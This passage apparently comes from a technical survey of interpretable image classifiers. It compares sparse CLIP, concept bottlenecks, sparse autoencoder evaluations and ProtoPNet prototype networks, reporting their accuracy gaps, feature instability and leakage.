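In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, without using an autoencoder. They used a ReLU to set negative values in the model's output to zero, and enlarged the output to 55,296 numbers, 72 times as many as usual. These two changes were enough to make more than 99 percent of the numbers zero for a typical image.

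The sparse model matched an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison on most classification tests. Both models classified images without training on the test categories, by comparing each image's vector with the text vectors of the class names. The sparse model averaged 75.6 percent across six general benchmarks, and the ordinary one averaged 75.1 percent. The sparse model was worse at matching pictures to captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several subjects.

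A third approach uses the autoencoder only to guide training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet while penalising changes that activate new autoencoder features. The resulting model reached 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 81.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. A simple penalty on any change to CLIP's vectors reached 82.8 percent, so the autoencoder added only 0.1 percentage points.

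This fine-tuning method makes it possible to see how training changed the network. The original CLIP model mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature had become stronger. With ordinary fine-tuning, only 19 percent of the original features remained, so such a comparison would have been of little use. The final classifier still uses the full, dense vector, so it isn't a concept bottleneck, and its accuracy doesn't show how well a readable classifier would perform.

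### The accuracy gaps compared

The table gives the accuracy gap for each system that has one. ViT-L/14 is a larger version of CLIP's image encoder than ViT-B/16, and ViT-B/32 is a coarser version. In the counts of active features, "about 5" is the number of features that make up 95 percent of a class's score. The other counts include all the features active on one input.

| System | Dataset | Underlying network | Active features | Opaque | Sparse | Gap |
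|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 | no fixed number | 80.2% | 79.5% | 0.7 |
| Discover-then-Name, restricted | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 | about 5 | 80.2% | 60.2% | 20.0 |
| Concepts labelled by GPT-4.1 | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | about 5 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |
| Concepts labelled by GPT-4.1 | CUB birds | ResNet-18 | about 5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
| Concepts labelled by GPT-4.1 | Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | about 5 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 |
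| Weighted sum of text vectors | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | limited per image | 83.9% | 84.5% | −0.6 |
| Weighted sum of text vectors | Average of 11 datasets | CLIP ViT-L/14 | limited per image | 87.4% | 87.0% | 0.4 |
| ClasSAE, most accurate version | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 444 | 83.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 |
| Sparse CLIP | ImageNet, no training on its classes | ViT-L/14, newly trained | about 470 | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0.9 |
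| Autoencoder inserted into CLIP | ImageNet, no training on its classes | CLIP ViT-B/32 | about 920 | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning with an autoencoder penalty | ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 | decides from the full vector | 81.3% | 82.9% | −1.6 |
| Decoder of mouse brain activity | Direction of moving stripes | POYO+ | 20 | about 45% | just above 40% | almost 5 |

Two of the comparisons combine results from different articles. Stępień and colleagues give no opaque baseline for ClasSAE, so the table uses the linear probe that Gong and colleagues report for the same version of CLIP. The result for the restricted version of Discover-then-Name comes from De Santis and colleagues, and its baseline comes from Rao and colleagues.

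The gaps in the table range from −1.6 to 20 points. Their size depends mainly on how well the sparse features preserve the network's information, how many of them the classifier can use, and what they were trained to do.

### Information lost in reconstruction

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of reconstruction most directly. It studies POYO+, a network that infers what a mouse was seeing from the activity of neurons in its visual cortex. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the network's last layer, so that this layer received the rebuilt vector instead of the original. The best autoencoder kept 20 of its 192 features active and reproduced 88.5 percent of the variation in the vectors.

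The mice had watched striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five rates. The original network identified the direction about 45 percent of the time, and the rate about as often. With the autoencoder, both figures fell to just over 40 percent. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for direction and 20 percent for rate. The network therefore lost up to 15 percent of its advantage over guessing on direction and up to 20 percent on rate, though Freeman and colleagues describe its performance as preserved.

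In return, the features became more specific. A typical autoencoder feature responded to 40 percent of the combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90 percent for a typical unit of the original network.

Gong and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's vectors from text vectors with almost no loss. Without any training on the test categories, the rebuilt vectors classified 69.73 percent of images correctly across the 11 datasets, compared with 69.69 percent for the originals. A linear classifier will perform about as well on a nearly perfect copy of a vector as on the vector itself. The result confirms that the chosen concepts can reproduce what CLIP encodes, but the accuracy would be the same if every concept had the wrong name.

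Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee accuracy if the classifier uses the features in a very simple way. Stępień and colleagues applied their scoring rule, which counts active features, to a standard autoencoder that reproduced 97 percent of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and it classified only 0.2 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The information must still have been there, but counting active features couldn't extract it. The rule ignores how strongly each feature responds, which may also explain part of ClasSAE's own gap.

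### Fewer features, larger gaps

De Santis and colleagues measured how many concepts a classifier uses. For each image and class, they multiplied every concept's value by its weight, ignored the signs, and counted how many of the largest products were needed to reach 95 percent of the total. If the products are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10 and the first three reach 9.6, so the count is three. They averaged the counts over all images and classes. This average includes many classes that obviously don't fit a given image, so the winning class may need more concepts than the average.

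When De Santis and colleagues limited Discover-then-Name to about five features by this measure, its ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell to 60.2 percent. With the CLIP version of ResNet-50, it fell to 46.7 percent, from the 72.9 percent Rao and colleagues reported without this limit. The small gaps in the original article therefore depend on using many features. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a few of CLIP's general concepts may not be enough to identify a class.

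The paper's own concepts, taken from a network already trained for the task, gave higher accuracy when the number of concepts was limited. ImageNet accuracy was 72.2 percent with about five concepts and averaged 73.6 percent over limits between 5 and 30. The accuracy gap was largest for skin lesions, at 6.6 points.

Even with 30 features per class, a classifier may be less accurate than an opaque model. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared several bottlenecks with about 30 nonzero weights per class, and an opaque model was more accurate than all of them on every dataset. Classifiers do better on easier tasks. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), linear classifiers had to distinguish only 100 ImageNet classes. Those using vectors from the image network DINOv3, or from autoencoders trained on it, were more than 90 percent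 accurate in 18 of 19 cases.

### Whether the features learn the task

CHiQPM, which adapts its features to a short rule, lost only 0.8 points on ImageNet, while the bottleneck with concepts labelled by GPT-4.1 lost 4.0 points using a nearly identical network, which it left unchanged. However, the two methods' limits count features differently, and CHiQPM's features are unnamed.

ClasSAE is an autoencoder trained on class labels, and the versions that reconstructed less of the variation in CLIP's vectors were more accurate classifiers. The three versions reproduced 93, 91 and 86 percent of that variation, and their accuracy was 75.0, 78.9 and 79.9 percent respectively. Stępień and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction and class separation compete for the same capacity.

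In small-scale tests, Qin and colleagues added an L1 penalty or TopK to CLIP's training. Both made the output very sparse almost immediately and reduced accuracy. With the ReLU, the number of active features fell gradually, and the final model was considerably more accurate. The researchers suggest that gradual sparsity works better because a network needs its full capacity early in training.

Sparse CLIP has a fairly small accuracy advantage over adding an autoencoder to an existing CLIP model. Across the same six benchmarks, adding an autoencoder lowered average accuracy from 57.5 to 56.6 percent, while Sparse CLIP scored half a percentage point higher than its dense counterpart. The models also differed in size and training data.

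### When a feature carries more than its name

A concept bottleneck is readable only if its features contain what their names describe and little else. Leakage occurs when a feature also carries information about the class beyond what its name describes. Suppose a feature called "yellow beak" is about 0.9 for California gulls and 0.7 for Herring gulls, although both species have yellow beaks. The classifier can separate the two species by checking whether the value is above 0.8. A person reading the explanation would see that the bird was classified as a California gull because it has a yellow beak, which doesn't distinguish it from a Herring gull.

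Careless labelling can make this much worse. One earlier system assigned each concept to certain classes and then looked for it only in images of those classes. If "hooked beak" can be marked only in photographs of one species, learning to detect a hooked beak is nearly the same as learning to detect the species. De Santis and colleagues replaced this system's concepts with random words, and it still almost matched the opaque model on CUB while using only one or two concepts per decision. When they looked for every concept in all the images, accuracy dropped substantially.

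Leakage can also occur without any such mistake, just because there are many concepts. Suppose a network's vector has two numbers, a and b, and the bottleneck has two meaningless concepts, "banana" with the value a + b and "thunder" with the value a − b. A classifier can recover a by adding the two values and halving the result, and b by subtracting "thunder" from "banana" and halving the result. Once a bottleneck has about as many concepts as the network's vector has numbers, a dense final layer can usually recover the whole vector, whatever the concepts are called.

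Limiting the number of concepts makes leakage harder. On CUB, classifiers using concepts from De Santis and colleagues' autoencoder were more accurate than those using random words when about three to five concepts accounted for a decision, but about equally accurate with ten or more. The result for about five concepts is therefore better evidence that the concepts themselves matter than the result for ten or more. Some leakage may still remain, because even the tightly limited classifiers with random words did far better than chance.

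A bottleneck that uses hundreds of features per image can match an opaque classifier's accuracy without being readable. Each feature may have a sensible name, but if 400 features contribute equally to a score, the five listed first in the explanation account for only 1.25 percent of it. The rest can carry information that no one will check. Contributions are rarely so even, but the number of active features alone doesn't show how uneven they are. Sparse CLIP has about 470 active features on an ImageNet photograph, so its small accuracy gap doesn't show that a person could follow its decisions.

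Sparse CLIP's features aren't much more coherent than chance. Qin and colleagues measured the similarity between images that activate the same feature, on a scale where 1 means identical. Sparse CLIP scored 0.55, an autoencoder added to an existing CLIP model scored 0.52, and the average for the whole image collection was 0.49.

ClasSAE also labels features with classes instead of visible properties, which limits what they explain. Some features serve a single class, and these explain no more than that class's logit does. Features that several classes share could be more useful, but someone would still have to look at the images to work out what those classes have in common.

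Discover-then-Name trains its features without class labels, but the names it gives them can still mislead. One explanation for a photograph of a junkyard lists "toaster", apparently because of a corroded metal surface. The feature may be a good reason for the classification, but its name would make a reader expect a toaster in the photograph.

### Asking a model to write out its reasons

Multimodal language models, which accept images and text, can classify a picture and give reasons in words. This requires no concept layer, but the answer need not depend on those reasons. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for an explanation affects accuracy.

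Four models received one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes, then had to classify a new picture. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects. In the simplest condition, the models gave only a label. In the others, they also had to write a short explanation, list visible features, construct if-then rules, or define the classes in description logic, a formal language that a computer can check.

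Average accuracy was 93.8 percent with the label alone, about 93.6 percent with a short explanation in ordinary language, and 90.1 percent with an explanation in description logic. Another language model rated how well the explanations covered the important visual features. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5 for ordinary language and 2.3 for description logic.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1 to 83.0 percent. The other three averaged 92.5 percent, down from 93.3, and one of them, Llama 4 Scout, improved slightly. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that developers haven't trained these models to produce formal logic while classifying. If so, the drop is due more to the difficulty of the format than to a general conflict between accuracy and explanation.

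## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Bottlenecks built from random words can classify birds well above chance, so a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that its features are meaningful. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's features may be concepts that the network has learned, or just one of many ways to divide up its vectors. Nobody has a list of the network's true concepts to check them against, so researchers compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, with partly random autoencoders, and with one another, mostly on language models.

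### Detecting a concept that someone has named

If a network has a feature for basketball players, a classifier that can use this feature should need only a few labelled examples to detect them. A classifier that reads the network's raw vector has to find the right combination of thousands of numbers.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this reasoning on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, they took the vector that the language model Gemma 2 9B computes at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They gave this vector directly to five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The autoencoder classifiers also used logistic regression, but on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the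 "yes" and "no" examples.

The researchers chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, because trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have favoured autoencoders. They then compared test results with and without autoencoder classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without autoencoder classifiers.

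They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipping up to half of the labels. The autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

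Earlier researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoders, which may have come from an unequal comparison. When both kinds of classifier used only the last token, the autoencoder classifier did better on 2.2 percent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 percent when it could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the simpler classifier still used only the last token. When the simpler classifier could also combine all the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

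Peng and colleagues explain such results by pointing out that an autoencoder computes its features from the network's vector, so the features can't contain more information about a concept than the vector does. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a network's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect already labelled concepts, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real.

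### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the scores researchers use as evidence that features are real. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on language models and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, which largely determined what each feature responded to.

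In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87. At detecting a concept from a single feature, the trained autoencoders scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.69. At changing one fact in a model's output while leaving others alone, the trained autoencoders scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.73.

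These figures make the restricted autoencoders look more random than they were. The second version did best overall, but a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36 percent of a direction's squared length free to change (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), and its encoder could also learn freely. The editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62 with completely fixed directions, and only about 30 percent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7 with a random encoder. In concept detection, however, completely fixed directions matched the trained autoencoder at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. Each autoencoder had at least 73,728 features, so some were bound to correlate with a given concept by chance.

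When two autoencoders tie, the score can't show whether training found meaningful directions. Training may still have found some, because the autoencoders can differ in ways that the score doesn't measure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Their other experiment tested the features more directly, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and still miss most of the rare features, which could be a serious problem for anyone looking for a subtle mark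 that few images show.

### Different features from the same data

If an autoencoder finds concepts that belong to the network, a second one trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and only 30 percent on the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features.

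The features of TopK autoencoders overlapped less than those of autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so being able to give a feature a sensible name doesn't show that another autoencoder would learn it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's vectors, but not a complete list of what the network uses.

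Unshared features aren't necessarily noise. If a network's vectors lie on a flat plane, one autoencoder might describe it with the directions north, south, east and west, and another with northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. Either set can rebuild every point, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction in the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an older language model. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region each time. But removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

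One method tries to make features more stable by tying each one to typical points in the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs in the original comparison all started from the same cluster centres, so their agreement couldn't show that the method itself made the features stable.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matching features from different autoencoders have similar effects on an image network's output. Li removed a feature from a layer of DINOv2 or of SigLIP, which was trained on images and text, and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the matching feature from another autoencoder. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The pass rate was 12 percent in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 percent in a late layer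 of SigLIP, and 70 percent in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller autoencoder.

When the second autoencoder had fixed random directions, no pairs passed, which was almost inevitable. If c is the cosine between two directions, the error at the layer itself is at least 1 − c², so meeting the same limit there requires a cosine of at least 0.87. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never comes that close to a given feature. The control still shows that pairs don't pass by accident, so the 12 to 70 percent is good evidence that some features don't depend on the random start.

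### Features that drop out, and features that do little

A feature can also be unreliable within a single autoencoder. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active when the text was reworded without changing its meaning. In TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, rare features, active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, stayed active 64.5 percent of the time with k at 32 and 49.7 percent with k at 128, while reconstruction improved as k increased.

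This happens because TopK has a sharp cutoff. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5, 3, 1.02 and 1.01. If rewording the text lowers the third score to 1.00, that feature drops out, although the evidence for it has hardly changed. Rare features tend to be close to the cutoff, and a larger k puts more scores near it. Of the active features nearest the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out after rewording, compared with 0.6 percent of those furthest from it. Training the autoencoder to keep the original features ranked above their closest competitors raised the rare features' chance of staying active by 8.8 percentage points.

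Huang and colleagues studied only text. A similar test for images could use two photographs of the same bird in slightly different light. If the feature for a small wing mark were active in only one photograph, an explanation based on that feature would be hard to trust.

Even a reliable, readable feature may have little effect on the network. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them once by how interpretable their features were and once by how well activating a feature steered the model towards a concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with only about 50 active features, but it disappeared when the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's predictions of the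 next word. People who want to know what drives an output therefore can't just pick the features that are easiest to name.

### Better results on some image networks

Olson and colleagues obtained more favourable results with image networks. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from either a network's raw vector or its sparse autoencoder features. They tested the classifiers on ordinary photographs and on harder images of the same classes. The table gives the accuracy with the raw vector, then with the autoencoder.

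| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

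The autoencoder helped in 7 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was a loss of almost 9 points, for DINOv2 on art. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for every classifier and suspect that careful tuning would have improved the results for the raw vectors. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned their baselines, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

The tasks also differed. Olson and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the same ImageNet photographs they used for the classifiers, which may have made the classes easier to separate. The language autoencoders came from general collections trained by other researchers. The language classifiers also kept at most 128 features, while the image classifiers could use all of them. An image network's summary vector describes the whole picture, whereas the vector for a text's last token may leave out relevant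 information.

The type of network may matter more than whether it processes images or text. ResNet did worse with an autoencoder on every test, and Olson and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained only on ImageNet and its features were less general. Researchers would need to run the same tuned comparison on both kinds of network to separate these explanations.

### Known and unknown concepts

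Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results by distinguishing between two uses. Autoencoders did badly in tests where someone had named a concept beforehand and wanted to detect it or make a model express it. They argue that autoencoders are more promising for finding an unknown concept that answers a question. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

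This is the use that matters for classification tasks that people can't do, because nobody can name the relevant concepts beforehand. The only labels available for the retinal photographs are the patients' sexes. A linear classifier trained on these labels can predict sex from the network's vector, but its output is a single score that may combine many visible differences. An autoencoder can give researchers separate candidate features, and they can then look at the photographs that activate each one.

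Kantamneni and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. An autoencoder feature for punctuation led them to an unexpected flaw in a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. This was an unknown concept in Peng and colleagues' sense. But they then found the same flaw without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary classifier on other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. They still see a theoretical advantage in autoencoders, which can identify several independent features, while an ordinary classifier can identify only the most relevant broad one.

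Instability is also less damaging in this use. A feature that appears in only one of five autoencoders is still a possible hypothesis, so training several autoencoders will produce more candidates. A candidate is useful if it holds up on new images, as the pathologists' tumour feature did on new patients.

### Butterflies that look alike

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested this use where the answers were already known. It first compared autoencoders with simpler ways to find patterns in DINOv3's vectors, using photographs of scenes in which people had labelled the objects. For 26 percent of the object classes, at least one autoencoder feature was a reasonably good match. The figure was 8 percent for principal component analysis, which looks for the directions that account for most of the variation, and 3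 percent for k-means, which sorts the vectors into clusters. A newer type of autoencoder reached 58 percent.

The comparison with principal component analysis was uneven because it supplied only 256 candidates, while the autoencoder supplied 16,384. But k-means supplied as many candidates as the autoencoder and still did much worse.

The researchers then turned to *Heliconius* butterflies. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, but specialists know small differences between them. The researchers trained autoencoders on 24,800 butterfly images without telling them the species. They then used the species labels to rank the features by

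2 × |AUC − 0.5|,

where the AUC measures how well a feature's highest activation in each image separates the two subspecies. An AUC of 0.95 gives 0.9, and so does an AUC of 0.05, because a feature that is active mainly on the other subspecies is just as useful.

In all three pairs, the highest-ranked feature matched a mark that specialists already used: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of a red patch on the forewing. In each pair, three to five of the top five features matched known marks. One of the images that most strongly activated a feature turned out to have the wrong species label.

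This is the closest test so far of what a learner would need from an autoencoder on a task like the gull one, but a co-author who knew the butterflies judged the matches. Someone looking for an unknown mark would have no list of known marks to check against, and ranking thousands of features produces false leads. If none of 16,384 features differed between two groups, about 16 would still pass a test at p < 0.001 by chance. Rare marks would also be harder to find. When Beattie and colleagues used the method on fish, it recovered body parts that took up many image patches more reliably than those that took up few. They leave the discovery of new traits to future work.

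### Traits from insect photographs

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) wanted to record the physical traits of insects and other small animals, such as spiders, a task that normally takes experts a long time. They trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's vectors for BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of specimen photographs, of which about 9 percent have species labels. They then had a language model describe the autoencoder's features.

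For each species, they counted how often each feature was strongly active and divided by the total count for all features. They did the same for the genus, the group of closely related species it belongs to. They kept a feature if both shares passed a minimum and the species' share was higher than the genus's. For example, a feature that made up 2 percent of a species' strong activations and 1 percent of its genus's would qualify. They then drew boxes around where the feature was active in three photographs and asked a language model that accepts images to describe the trait. This produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 photographs.

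Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale. Descriptions averaged 3.91 with the boxes and 3.15 when the model was given only the photographs. The boxes helped the model, but the researchers didn't test boxes from a simpler method such as k-means. Their comparison with Grad-CAM consists of examples, without ratings.

A plausible description may still be useless for telling species apart. The published examples describe two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, as having the same thin, elongated, light brown, segmented legs, a description that would fit many spiders. The selection rule accepts any excess over the genus, however small, and the language model may leave out any subtle difference the feature responded to.

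The researchers also trained BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, on the descriptions. Its accuracy at naming insect species in a separate set of photographs rose from 34.8 to 39.9 percent. Training on the same photographs with only the species names raised it to 39.6 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from seeing more labelled insects, and the traits that the autoencoder had helped to find added only 0.3 percentage points. A newer model, BioCLIP 2, improved from 55.3 to 56.2 percent with the traits, but the researchers didn't report a version trained on species names alone.

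## Networks designed to be interpretable: prototypes and additive models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable features in networks that were not trained to be readable. Another approach is to choose the form of the explanation first, then train a network that can only compute its answers in that form. Prototype networks classify photographs by comparing patches of a new picture with patches of training pictures. Additive networks work on tables of measurements, adding up curves that a person can plot.

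### Patches of one bird compared with patches of others

People often explain how they recognised a bird by pointing to its head or wing and saying that it looks like the head or wing of a known species. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network designed to classify birds in this way.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of between 128 and 512 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are vectors of the same length. For every prototype, it finds the cell with the closest vector and converts the squared distance d² between the two into a similarity score:

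log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give scores of 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7, so a close match scores much higher than a loose one. The logit for each species is a weighted sum of these scores.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, while the weights in the final sum stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the loss has a term that pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and another that pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.

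After this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers with no corresponding image. The second stage therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly, the top two logits are far enough apart, and certain other conditions hold.

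The last stage refits the weights of the final sum, with an L1 penalty on the weights that connect a species to other species' prototypes. The penalty shrinks most of these weights to about zero. Without it, an explanation could rely on statements such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

### Scoring a woodpecker

In one published example, the network correctly identifies a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype from another red-bellied woodpecker's head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype.

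To complete the calculation, suppose that each species has only these two kinds of prototype and that there is one rival species, whose head and wing prototypes score 2.4 and 1.8. With the weights from the first stage of training, the logits are

Red-bellied woodpecker: 6.499 + 4.392 − 0.5 × (2.4 + 1.8) = 8.79

Rival: 2.4 + 1.8 − 0.5 × (6.499 + 4.392) = −1.25.

If the last stage sets the negative weights to zero and leaves the others at 1, the logits become 10.89 and 4.2. The predicted species stays the same and the explanation is simpler, since the head contributes 60 percent of the score and the wing 40 percent.

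To show where a match occurred, the researchers stretch the grid of similarity scores over the photograph and draw the smallest box that contains the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels. A person sees a box on the new bird, the training patch it matched and the score. A heatmap would show only the location. The network computes its logits from these scores, whereas the XNN of Qi and colleagues approximates a logit that another network has already computed.

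### The accuracy gap on birds

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011 with six underlying image networks, and trained each network without prototypes for comparison. All the photographs were cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | Without prototypes | With prototypes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
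| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |

Prototypes made the two weakest networks more accurate and the other four less accurate. For someone who can choose any of the six, the relevant gap is 2.1 percentage points, between the best opaque result (82.3 percent) and the best prototype result (80.2 percent).

Cropping the photographs affects scores more than using prototypes does. Three of the prototype networks scored between 72.7 and 75.7 percent on whole photographs, four to six points lower than on cropped ones.

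Adding the logits of three prototype networks raised accuracy on cropped photographs to 84.8 percent, close to the 85.1 percent of one of the best opaque classifiers at the time. The combined score is still a sum of similarities, but it uses 30 prototypes per species, too many for most people to check. Combining several opaque networks would probably have raised accuracy too.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the prototypes because, as *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out, prototype networks also adapt the underlying image network while they learn the prototypes. The paper also describes recent work that avoids this problem by splitting the last layer of an already trained classifier into prototypes, with no loss of accuracy.

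Newer prototype networks have narrowed the gap slightly. The network in *Diverse by Design* (2026) reached 81.7 percent on CUB with DenseNet-161 and ten prototypes per species, half a percentage point below the opaque DenseNet-161 of 2018. The comparison is rough because the two networks may have differed in training and in how their photographs were prepared.

### Patches that match only for the network

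The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns.

The network treats two patches as similar if their vectors are close, but they may not look similar to a person. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes the training losses as rewarding correct labels, closeness to some prototype and distance from other species' prototypes. None of these losses depends on how similar the patches look to people. The box can also mislead, because each cell's vector draws on an area of the photograph larger than the cell, so the detail that produced a match may lie outside the box.

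*Diverse by Design* shows ProtoPNet's prototypes for the American goldfinch, of which five show background and two show the wing. Chen and colleagues had noticed background prototypes and suggested removing them automatically by looking for prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several species. This method would miss a background that appears with only one species, which is the kind most likely to mislead the classifier.

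*OPAL* (2026) uses CUB's body-part labels to score prototypes on consistency and stability. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that mark the same body part from one photograph to the next, and ProtoPNet scored 28.3. Stability is how often the marked part stays the same after a small disturbance to the photograph, and ProtoPNet scored 56.7 out of 100. A prototype taken from a goldfinch's wing may therefore match the wing on one bird and the tail on the next, even though the explanation shows the same wing patch both times.

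Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. OPAL's own network includes one mechanism that stops its prototypes from collapsing into each other and a second that ties each prototype to a single region. Removing both lowered accuracy only slightly but markedly reduced consistency and stability.

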